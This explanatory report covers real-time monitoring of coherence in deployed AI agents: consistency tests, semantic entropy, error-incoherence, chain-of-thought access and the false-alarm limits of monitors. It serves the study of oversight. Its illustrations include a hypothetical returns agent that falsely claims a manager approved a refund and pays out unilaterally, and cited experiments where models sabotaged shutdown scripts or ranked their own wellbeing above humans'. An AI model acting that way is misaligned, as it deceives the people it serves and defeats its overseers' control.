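# Real-time monitoring of AI coherence in deployed systems: what can be measured and by whom

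## What coherence means and who can see what

Many companies that use language models to answer customers, write software and carry out tasks through other programs monitor how these systems behave in use. Real-time coherence monitoring is the part of this work that checks for consistency. Coherence here means the consistency of a system's answers, reasoning, actions and character with one another and with its instructions, across samples, steps, contexts and time. A monitor is any process, automated or human, that examines a deployed system's activity and records or flags something about it. It works in real time if it does so early enough for someone to act while the session is still running. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring more broadly, as any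 type of measurement, potentially continuous, of a system already in at least partial working operation.

No single number measures coherence, because the word covers several properties and a system can have one without another.

### One session, five faults

Suppose an online shop handles returns with an agent, a language model that has access to the order database and the payment system. A customer asks whether she can return a kettle that she has taken out of its box, and the agent says yes. A few messages later she rephrases the question, and the agent says the shop does not take back opened goods. When she asks when her money would arrive, the agent puts the chance of a refund by Friday at 80%. When she asks about delays, it puts the chance of a refund after Friday at 40%. She asks for a recommendation, and the agent recommends a replacement over a refund, a refund over store credit,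 and store credit over a replacement. It then writes in its working notes that the order needs a manager's approval, tells the customer that a manager has approved it, and pays out without contacting anyone. By the fortieth message, its tone has gone from courteous to curt, and it is pressing her to buy an extended warranty, which the shop's instructions forbid.

Each of these faults breaks a different requirement:

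- The same question should get the same answer. The kettle question got two.
- Beliefs and probabilities should obey logic. A refund cannot arrive both by Friday and after it, so the two chances cannot add up to 120%.
- Preferences should not contradict each other. The three recommendations run in a circle, and no choice satisfies all of them.
- Stated reasoning should match the answer and the action. The notes called for an approval that the agent never sought.
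- Goals and character should hold steady over a long session. The agent ended up working against an instruction it had followed at the start.

When an answer changes, a monitor has to judge whether anything relevant has changed too. If the customer had mentioned between her two questions that the kettle was scratched, a different reply might have been correct. Differences in wording alone matter little. Rao and colleagues note that AI systems typically produce varying outputs from the same input, so a check that flagged every rephrasing would flag nearly every answer.

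Coherence is also different from being right. A second agent could refuse every return, including returns the law entitles customers to make. It would give the same refusal each time, write in its notes that it will refuse, do so, and stay polite to the end. This agent would meet all five requirements and harm every customer with a valid claim.

### Testing beliefs and preferences

Researchers have built fairly exact tests for logical beliefs and for consistent preferences, and both kinds show that a coherence score can be a poor measure of what a deployer cares about.

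In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested the coherence of beliefs by checking whether forecasts fit together, which anyone can do before the outcomes are known. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles and generated logically related ones, such as a negation, a paraphrase or a conditional version. They put each question to the model separately and tested the answers against ten rules. One rule requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability of both P and Q.

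The size of a violation is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's numbers, whatever happened. If the model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit under the market rules that the paper assumes is

V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

When q equals 1 − p, the expression in brackets is 1 and the profit is zero. For 50% and 60%, the profit is about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count any profit of at least that much as a failure. In their example, a model gives each of the two parties a 60% chance of winning a presidential election, which scores about 0.04 if one treats the two results as the only possibilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model of that year, failed the negation check on 58% of the market-based question pairs and the paraphrase check on 56%. Those rates are now out of date, but the method applies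 to any model that will state a probability.

How well consistency tracks accuracy depends heavily on which rule is tested. Paleka and colleagues compared violations with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better). Violations of the conditional rule correlated with worse forecasts, at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively, which makes it close to useless as a stand-in for accuracy. The sample of forecasters was small, and part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

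They also tried adjusting a model's forecasts to obey a chosen rule. The adjusted forecasts broke that rule less often, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. In the extreme case, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly but gives no information. It fails the conditional rule, because two of its 50% answers multiply to 25% where it would again answer 50%. This is a good reason to apply several rules at once.

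Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known test of coherence in preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from the gift of a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between two at a time by replying "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, sampled repeatedly, and used the counts to estimate the probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. Then they looked for circles like the one in the shop agent's advice. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

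A second measure asks whether one ranking can account for all the choices. The method gives each outcome x a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the means and variances to the observed choices and checked how well the fitted curves predicted what the model chose. Accuracy rose with the size of the model.

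There are two reasons to read this result narrowly. The test averages over both orders of the options, so a model that always replies "A" is scored as indifferent rather than inconsistent, and the test can miss instability that a customer would notice. It also measures only what a model says it prefers. When Mazeika and colleagues posed open-ended questions instead, the largest models named their own highest-ranked option somewhat more than 60% of the time, so the ranking does not predict a good deal of their behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used choices between real-world tasks and again found that coherence grows with capability. It also cites another 2026 comparison of stated and revealed preferences that found only moderate internal coherence. The trend seems fairly solid, but it is still unclear how coherent the models are.

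The same experiment is the clearest published case of preferences that are both coherent and objectionable. The choices of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, implied a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. A deployer could not have learned any of this from a high coherence score alone.

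### Who can see what

Both tests need only the model's answers, so anyone with an account can run them. The shop agent's false claim about the manager is harder to catch because nothing in the conversation looks wrong. Someone has to compare the conversation with the working notes or the payment record, so catching the claim depends on who has access to them. Besides the user, four kinds of party matter: the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who puts it into service (here, the shop); the assessor, an outside body that examines the developer or the deployer; and the regulator.

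Monitors can draw on roughly six levels of material. Outputs are the messages the system sends. Token probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each candidate for the next fragment of text, and so how close it came to writing something else. The chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes for itself before or between its answers and actions; it exists in raw form, but most customers get a summary. Activations are the numbers inside the network while it computes, which a small classifier called an activation probe can read. Tool logs record which programs the agent called and the results, and network logs record which outside machines it contacted.

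The table gives the usual position for a closed model, meaning one that the developer keeps on its own servers and sells access to.

| Material | User | Deployer | Developer | Assessor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Own sessions | All its sessions | Yes, within retention terms | Own tests; real traffic by agreement | Own tests; records on legal demand |
| Token probabilities | No | On some models | Yes | As a customer, or by agreement | As a customer, or on legal demand |
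| Summarised reasoning | If the deployer shows it | On request | Yes | As a customer | As a customer |
| Raw chain of thought | No | No | Yes | By agreement | On legal demand |
| Activations | No | No | Yes | By agreement, seldom | On legal demand, seldom |
| Tool and network logs | No | For tools it runs | For tools it hosts | By agreement | On legal demand |

An assessor or regulator therefore starts with the same access as an ordinary customer. Any further access depends on a contract with the developer or a law that gives the regulator power to request it.

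Much proposed monitoring relies on reading a model's reasoning, but the three largest American developers have nearly the same limits on whether customers see the raw text or only a summary. According to Anthropic's current developer page, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, the newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return no readable reasoning, only an encrypted copy that the customer's software passes back with the next message. Asking the model to set out its internal reasoning in the reply may not work either, because the service can refuse such requests on several of these models. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse.

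OpenAI states in its current guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, that it does not expose raw reasoning. Customers receive summaries only if they opt in, and for the latest models their organisation may first have to verify its identity. Google also provides summaries of Gemini's reasoning on request but withholds the full text. All three companies charge for reasoning that customers cannot read, and Google and OpenAI report its exact length. A deployer can therefore see that its agent's reasoning has doubled in length since last month, but not what the agent is reasoning about.

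Customers once had wider access to Claude's thinking. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, describes an earlier stage when Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full thinking, but customers had to contact their account team to get full thinking from the Claude 4 models.

If the shop compares the summary of the agent's reasoning with what the agent did, it is testing two models at once. If the summary doesn't mention the manager, the agent may not have mentioned the manager either, or the summarising model may have left that out. The developer can avoid this ambiguity by monitoring the raw text inside its own systems, though even that text may not reflect what caused the answer.

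Access to token probabilities is less clear. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, listed the probabilities as unsupported on reasoning models in documentation from the time of o3 and o4-mini. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, customers reported getting some probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but several of these models returned server errors when asked for more than one alternative per token. The tests whose code they posted had reasoning switched off. This is weak evidence, but if probabilities are available only with reasoning off, monitoring methods that rely on them may not work on the newest models, because GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request to switch reasoning off, according to OpenAI's guide.

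Deployers can see more when they run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells those who host its open-weight model where the raw reasoning appears in the output, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for the time being. A deployer who runs an open-weight model on its own machines can also read the token probabilities and the activations. It then has the access that the table lists for developers, but it also takes on the developer's work.

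Logs are the only kind of material where the deployer often has an advantage over the developer. The developer's servers handle the agent's request to issue a refund and any reply from the shop's software, but only the shop knows whether money left the account and whether a manager opened the case. The task's trajectory, which is the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results, is therefore split between the two companies. A rule that checks the shop's logs for a manager's entry before each large refund would have caught the false approval without access to the model's reasoning.

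### When the check happens

Such a rule can run at several points, and its usefulness depends on when it runs. If it runs between the agent and the payment system, it holds the refund until the approval arrives. Only a check before the action can prevent the loss, but it makes every customer wait, including the great majority whose sessions have no problems.

A monitor that runs alongside the session can alert staff, stop the agent or hand the customer over to a person, though the first wrong payment may already have gone out. Some faults only appear over time. No single message shows that the agent's character has shifted, so a monitor has to compare earlier and later parts of the conversation to detect it. The monitor can use summaries of the model's reasoning if the deployer has switched them on, because Anthropic and Google both stream them while the model is still working.

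Review after the session is slower and more thorough. A person or a judge model (a language model that scores or classifies another model's output) reads the whole transcript and can compare it with thousands of others. The shop can still recover the money or write to the customer, but it can no longer intervene in the session.

In periodic testing, the deployer puts a fixed set of questions to the system every night or every month, outside customers' sessions, and compares the results with earlier ones. The forecasting and preference tests are of this kind. Paleka and colleagues ran most of their forecasters on 5,000 sets of related questions, which nobody could do while a customer waits. Repeated testing can reveal drift, which is a change over time in how a served model behaves, whatever the cause. It cannot show whether the shop's agent is misleading the customer who is typing now. In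 this report, "real-time monitoring" means only checks made before an action or during a session.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Even a well-placed monitor's alerts are only as useful as the share of them that are true. That share depends on three rates. The detection rate is the proportion of real faults that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of sound cases that it flags by mistake. The base rate, which usually matters most, is the proportion of all cases that have real faults.

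If a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate checks a million sessions, 100 of which are faulty, it will flag 90 faulty sessions and 9,999 sound ones (1% of 999,900). Fewer than one in a hundred of those 10,089 alerts will be real. At five minutes per alert, staff will spend about 840 hours to find 90 faults, and the monitor will miss the other ten.

Better detection barely helps. A monitor that caught all 100 faults would still produce 9,999 false alerts. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 sound sessions. The results are much better when faults are common. If 10,000 of the million sessions were faulty, the original monitor would produce 9,000 true alerts and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half the alerts would be true. A monitor of this quality might therefore work well for contradictory answers about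 kettles, which could be frequent, and badly for an agent that invents approvals, which is hopefully rare.

The usual remedy is to run a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it passes on 81 of the 90 true alerts and about 100 of the false ones. A reviewer then has about 181 cases to examine, of which 45% are real. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because two judge models that read the same transcript will often wrongly flag the same odd but harmless sentence. When that happens, the second check adds little.

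Another problem with checks before an action is that they run many times in one session, so false alarms add up. If an agent takes 20 actions and a check wrongly stops 1% of sound ones, with independent errors, about 18% of faultless sessions will be interrupted at least once. A false-alarm rate that looks small per action can make the agent tiresome to use, and the deployer will be tempted to loosen the check.

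The calculation also relies on the true number of faulty sessions, which a real deployer seldom knows. The shop can count how many of its alerts prove correct, but it does not see the faults that raised no alert. To estimate a detection rate, somebody has to plant known faults or have people read a random sample of unflagged sessions. In the example above, ten faults remain among roughly 990,000 unflagged sessions, so a random sample would need about 99,000 sessions to contain one fault on average.

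## Measuring consistency by repeated sampling

Language models pick each fragment of text partly at random, so a customer who sends the same request ten times can get ten different replies. Comparing those replies requires no more access than the forecasting and preference tests did.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the replies spread over distinct meanings, and computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The bias–variance measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a mistake the model repeats every time, so it works only on questions with known answers.

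### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to detect confabulations, their word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model names the correct target of the drug sotorasib on some runs and a similar but wrong one on others, with the same instructions each time. The calculation has three steps:

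- Put the same question to the model several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples for sentence-length answers.
- Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. Another language model judges the entailment.
- Compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of the answers in group c.

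Suppose the online shop asks its agent the kettle question ten times. The agent accepts the return in six replies, refuses it in three, and leaves the decision to a manager in one. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if no two did. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of equally common answers, about 2.5 for this split.

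This is the simpler of two versions and counts each answer equally. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements, uses the weighted version and therefore needs token probabilities, which deployers may not be able to get from the newest closed models. Deployers without them can still use the simpler version, which Farquhar and colleagues found performed about as well.

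"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested the method on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with five sets of questions on subjects from trivia to school mathematics. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording, 0.698 for a method in which the model judges its own answer, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

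A score of 0.79 means that the wrong answer looks more certain than the right one in about a fifth of such pairs. That is good enough for deciding which replies staff should read first, but it is a weak basis for blocking a reply. The models tested are also long out of date, and Farquhar and colleagues withheld source passages that would have helped them, because with the passages the models made too few mistakes to study. A shop's agent, by contrast, is normally given the returns policy.

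The grouping step can also introduce errors. One model dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 in some samples and to 1998 in others. These answers are compatible, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation because the year alone does not entail the exact date. For the same reason, it would also separate "yes" and "yes, within 30 days" as answers to the kettle question.

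Long replies are harder to compare, since a second attempt at a paragraph may cover different facts without contradicting the first. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that it would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares each claim with 25 fresh replies to the whole prompt and records whether each reply supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. This method is simpler, but it gives a high inconsistency score to a claim that half the replies support and half leave out, even though none contradict it.

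More seriously for a monitor, semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If the shop's instructions contain an outdated returns policy, all ten replies will agree and the entropy will be 0, even though every customer will get the wrong answer.

Repeated sampling can also miss an inconsistency if it uses only one wording. The agent might always accept the return when the customer asks one way and always refuse it when she asks another. Each wording would then score 0 on its own, and only a test that mixes the two would show the contradiction.

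Ten samples can also agree by chance. If the agent refuses a valid return 10% of the time, ten samples have a 35% chance of containing no refusals. With 20 samples, the chance falls to 12%, at twice the cost.

### Steady answers, unsteady tasks

Current models rarely contradict themselves on short, clear questions. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues asked models from the Claude and ChatGPT families 175 such questions, 20 times each. A judge model counted replies as different positions only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. This test is looser than mutual entailment and would treat the two launch dates as one position. The average entropy was 0.06 nats. A model would score about that if it gave one dissenting reply in 20 on 30% of the questions and fully consistent replies on the rest.

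Graham and colleagues chose their questions to rule out two benign causes of variation, ambiguity and indifference. A model may interpret an ambiguous question in different reasonable ways from one run to the next. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. Most of the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

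The test by Mazeika and colleagues forced models to choose between outcomes even if they had no preference. Graham and colleagues report that when other researchers added a neutral option to similar comparisons, GPT-4o picked it every time. This is another reason to be cautious about the exchange rates between lives that the forced choices seemed to reveal.

Customers often ask ambiguous questions, so a deployer should expect more than 0.06 nats on live traffic, and part of the excess will come from the questions rather than the model. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring cases of incoherence, and they do not claim to have shown that frontier models are coherent.

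Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on narrow and mostly objectionable material, such as code with hidden security flaws. Average entropy rose by between 0.10 and 0.85 nats. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the original model took the same position every time, while the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of what it was. The two least consistent versions also lost 16 and 20 points on a school mathematics test, so general damage may explain part of the effect. In a few trials on politically slanted economics answers, mixing ordinary material into the training data restored consistency to the original level. A deployer that trains a model further on its own narrow data has good reason to run a test like this before and after.

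Results vary much more between runs for whole tasks than for single answers. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of a coding agent, built on the mid-range model GLM-5.1, five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 points on every run, failed one on every run, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

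*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several agents. The share of tasks whose result varied ranged from 18% for the agent it labels GPT-Sol to 46% for the one it labels Sonnet. Sonnet's share was 25% on a set of 87 tasks, so the rate depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. The average again hid this variation because gains and losses cancelled, and no agent's mean score rose by more than 0.03. A deployer who tracks only the average success rate could miss that nearly half of its tasks give different results from run to run.

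One measure in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) estimates the probability that an agent completes the same task on all of k attempts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also compares the kinds of action an agent takes across runs, their order, and how much the cost of successful runs varies. These differences are not always faults, since an agent may have several good ways to reach the same result.

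### Splitting error into bias and variance

None of this shows whether a model's mistakes are random or systematic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that directly, to learn whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and two of them are Anthropic staff.

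Their measure, which they now call error-incoherence, uses a standard statistical result that splits a model's average error into squared bias and variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes on every run, and it approaches 1 as the mistakes become random.

For multiple-choice questions, one form of the split uses the Brier score. Let y be a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, let f be the model's answer on one run in the same format, and let f̄ be the average of f over many runs. Then

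average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²,

where the two terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance.

Two hypothetical models each get 30% of answers wrong on questions with two options. Model A always fails on the same questions, while Model B has a 30% chance of failing on every question. On each question, B's average answer is 0.7 for the right option and 0.3 for the wrong one, so its squared bias is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, because it is off by 1 on both options, so B's average squared error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.60. Subtracting the squared bias leaves a variance of 0.42.

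| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence | Chance of five right answers in a row on a random question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: same questions every time | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 70% |
| Model B: at random on every question | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 17% |

The two models would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test, but they need different fixes. Model A needs correction on particular questions. Model B would improve if the deployer combined several of its answers.

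If a model errs at random on two-option questions with probability p, its error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that errs 1% of the time scores 0.99, while one that flips a coin scores 0.5. A model can therefore get a worse score by making fewer random errors, so error-incoherence means little without the error rate.

The choice of error score also matters. The appendix to *The Hot Mess of AI* also defines a version based on logarithms of the probabilities, under which model B scores almost exactly 1 if it picks a single option on each run.

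### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questionnaires on safety matters such as self-preservation. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a simple mathematical optimiser.

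On the two sets of knowledge questions, they collected 30 answers per question, three with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. The measured variance therefore includes the effect of changing the examples as well as chance. In the main results for the commercial models, they asked for a probability for each option instead of a single letter, so that the answers could reflect uncertainty.

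Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that, on all the tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to draw longer reasoning, so difficulty could account for this. They therefore compared runs on the same question, and error-incoherence was still much higher when a model reasoned for longer than its median for that question. This does not prove that long reasoning causes erratic answers, since some questions may offer plausible long arguments for more of the options.

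Raising the reasoning setting, by contrast, improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The warning sign is therefore a run that is unusually long for its setting, and lowering the setting would not help. OpenAI and Google report the length of the hidden reasoning, so a deployer could resample replies whose reasoning was unusually long. Nobody appears to have tested this as a monitoring method, so it is only a reasonable guess for models newer than those in the study.

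The results on model size were mixed. For Qwen3 on the general knowledge questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but higher on the hardest ones, where bias fell faster than variance. In the optimiser experiment, bias also fell much faster than variance as models grew. Because the score rises as random errors become rarer, part of any increase with size may come from the formula. This does not explain the finding on reasoning length, since accuracy fell as reasoning got longer.

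With 320 samples per science question from o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. For model B, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.42 to 0.042 and the total error from 0.60 to about 0.22. For model A, it would change neither.

### The dispute over the interpretation

Much of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence", the measure's original name. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the study defines the word technically and then draws conclusions about incoherence in the everyday sense. By that definition, a broken model that gives the same output to every question is perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost wholly incoherent, although it makes hardly any errors. One commenter added that the best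 strategy in many games involves deliberate randomness, which the measure could treat as a defect.

The post also disputes the emphasis on model size. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. Graham and colleagues later reanalysed the study's raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency improve as models grow. The results are mixed and depend on the choice of measure, so they give little support to a general claim that larger models are less coherent.

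The main disagreement is about what the results imply for future systems. Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures may look more like industrial accidents than a model pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to have. The critic replies that a small model's systematic errors may reflect inability, which doesn't show what a capable model would try to do. A model that hid its aims and behaved well during testing could also look erratic but friendly.

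A defender in the comments answered that a capable system with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, so errors that come mostly from variance are evidence against that possibility. But he thought this evidence was extremely weak, which seems about right for question-answering experiments on models from 2025.

One of the researchers replied under the post. He accepted some of the criticism, agreed that parts of the writing had overstated the implications, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The abstract on the ICLR website still uses "incoherence", but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and its summary now describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. The researchers still consider the result on long tasks their most robust finding, and the critic accepts that they could fairly have reported it.

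Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, makes a more practical objection. An agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh everything and still choose badly. To tell these apart, the post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision and, if the fault remains, giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more. The post reports no results, but the shop could try this on its warranty problem by repeating the sales instruction just before message 40. If the agent then stopped pushing the warranty, it had probably lost track of the instruction.

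### What a deployer could run

Cost is the main obstacle to running semantic entropy on every reply. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the method always requires several answers. With ten samples, the shop pays for ten extra replies, including any hidden reasoning, for each one it sends. It also pays to group the answers, which takes 18 entailment judgements if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. The samples can be generated in parallel, but the customer still waits for the slowest one and then for the grouping.

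Because repeated sampling takes extra compute, researchers have trained activation probes to replace it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the probes as needing less compute, and *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses semantic entropy as a baseline for them. Customers of a closed model cannot run these probes themselves.

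Checking only a sample of the traffic requires relatively few extra replies. If the shop handles a million sessions with 20 replies each, sampling every reply ten more times would take 200 million extra replies. Doing this for one reply in each of 10,000 sessions would take 100,000, an increase of 0.5% over the original traffic. The shop would do this after the sessions end, so it would be review rather than real-time monitoring.

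For each chosen reply, the shop restores the conversation up to that point, blocks all actions, and asks for ten fresh replies. Grouping two replies together when the shop would accept both will produce fewer false alarms than requiring strict entailment. Staff then read the replies with the highest entropy and a random sample of those with zero entropy, because an error repeated every time also produces zero entropy. If they find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen zero-entropy replies, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all zero-entropy replies are wrong.

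Actions are harder to repeat because running a refund task ten times on the live system could issue ten refunds. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about averaging, noting that an agent usually cannot restore the earlier state and try again. The shop can replay tool results from its logs, but only until the agent makes a request that was not in the original run. After that, the shop needs a test copy of its order and payment systems.

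The bias–variance measure belongs in such a test environment because it needs correct answers, which live customers' questions don't come with. The shop could have staff settle the right outcome for 200 past returns and run each case 30 times whenever it changes the model or the instructions. From those 6,000 results, it could count the cases that the agent always gets right, always gets wrong, or gets right only sometimes. The shop would hardly need the ratio then, because these counts are easier to act on. Consistent failures point to the instructions or the model's knowledge, and mixed results show where a second opinion might help.

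Repeated sampling can also work in real time if the deployer saves it for a few important decisions. Before a large refund, the shop could ask the agent for its decision three times, let the payment system act only if all three agree, and otherwise send the case to staff. Suppose each decision is to pay or refuse, and the agent is wrong 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. All three decisions would be wrong in about one case in 8,000, and about 14% of cases would go to staff. If the agent instead gets the same 5% of cases wrong every time, the three decisions will always agree, and every error will go through without staff seeing it.

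## Products and a draft proposal that score coherence directly

A deployer who does not want to build a sampling test can buy a ready-made coherence score. Splunk, a Cisco company that sells system-monitoring software, offers one in a product for overseeing AI agents that came with Cisco's purchase of Galileo. A more ambitious score exists only as a proposal, written in May 2026 by Leonardo Melegassi of the Brazilian company Catellix.

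### Splunk's yes/no score

Splunk's *Reasoning Coherence*, the documentation for the evaluator of that name, defines a score of 1 for coherent reasoning and 0 for incoherent reasoning. The evaluator scores one call to a model at a time. A judge model reads the user's latest message, the deployer's instructions, any attached content, the reasoning or its summary, the tools that the agent called, and the final output of that call. Any of these faults should produce a 0:

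- a contradiction that the agent does not openly retract and justify
- a conclusion or planned action that does not follow from the earlier steps
- circular reasoning, or an unexplained change of position
- a choice of tool that conflicts with the request or the earlier reasoning
- reasoning that departs from the latest instructions
- a web search for common knowledge, or one made when a more suitable tool was available

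The last two concern obedience and efficiency more than consistency, so a score of 0 is hard to interpret without the judge's accompanying explanation.

The system can ask for several verdicts on the same call to reduce random variation. Splunk advises customers to set a minimum score and send anything lower to a person. On a yes/no scale, a minimum score only makes sense for an average over several verdicts or calls. Every verdict requires at least one extra model call, and Splunk's *Configure evaluators* explains how to score only a sample of the traffic. Sampling is fine for comparing two versions of an agent, but it leaves the skipped sessions unchecked.

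If the online shop switched this evaluator on, the judge would be most likely to catch the pressure to buy a warranty, because its input includes both the shop's instructions and the message that breaks them. It could catch the false approval if the note about needing a manager and the payment were in the same call, but in separate calls each might look sound. It could also catch the circular recommendations if the agent gave them in one message. It would probably miss the conflicts between the two kettle answers and between the two refund probabilities, because each pair was split across different calls.

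The score does not measure truth. An agent that applies an outdated returns policy step by step should still get a 1. Splunk's definition uses the words "causally support", but a judge that reads text can only check whether the steps would justify the action, not whether they produced it.

Splunk also tells the judge not to penalise empty or missing reasoning. This is fair to an agent that writes none, but when a closed model hides its reasoning, a high average score may only mean the judge had little reasoning to assess. The shop should therefore record how much reasoning each scored call contained and report calls with no reasoning separately.

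### A proposal from network monitoring

Melegassi (2026) published *MVPS AI-Coherence Extension* as an Internet-Draft, the working-document format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and submission gives it no standing as a standard. The proposal seeks only "Informational" status and carries the IETF's usual notice to cite it only as work in progress. Its expiry date was 28 November 2026. A companion draft from June cites a version 01, but it is unconfirmed whether Melegassi renewed the proposal after it expired.

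The proposal extends his earlier method for networks, which compares what several observation points see at the same moment. Here the observation points are copies of a model running on different servers. Melegassi defines four quantities between 0 and 1, where 1 means full coherence:

- C₁ concerns timing. In the network version, it checks whether signals seem to travel faster than light can in optical fibre. For model servers, it should reveal hardware faults and stalled queues.
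- C₂ compares the meaning of the copies' replies. Software turns each token (fragment of text) into a point in a space where related words lie close together, so a reply becomes a cloud of points.
- C₃ compares the copies' attention patterns, the internal numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others.
- C₄ is the share of replies that stay roughly the same when software rewords the question.

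For C₂, Melegassi uses the 2-Wasserstein distance between two clouds μ and ν, given by

W₂(μ, ν)² = min E‖x − y‖²,

where the minimum is over all ways of matching the points x of one cloud with the points y of the other. It is the least average squared distance that the points would have to move to turn one reply into the other. With N copies and K rewordings,

C₄ = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ 1[ W₂(μᵢ, μᵢₖ) < δ ],

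where μᵢ is copy i's original reply, μᵢₖ is its reply to rewording k, and δ is a threshold that the operator sets. The bracket counts 1 if the reply stayed close and 0 otherwise.

Another quantity, D², measures how far the readings are from their normal pattern. If D² looks normal for the first three readings but C₄ is low, the system gets the label "coherent but false".

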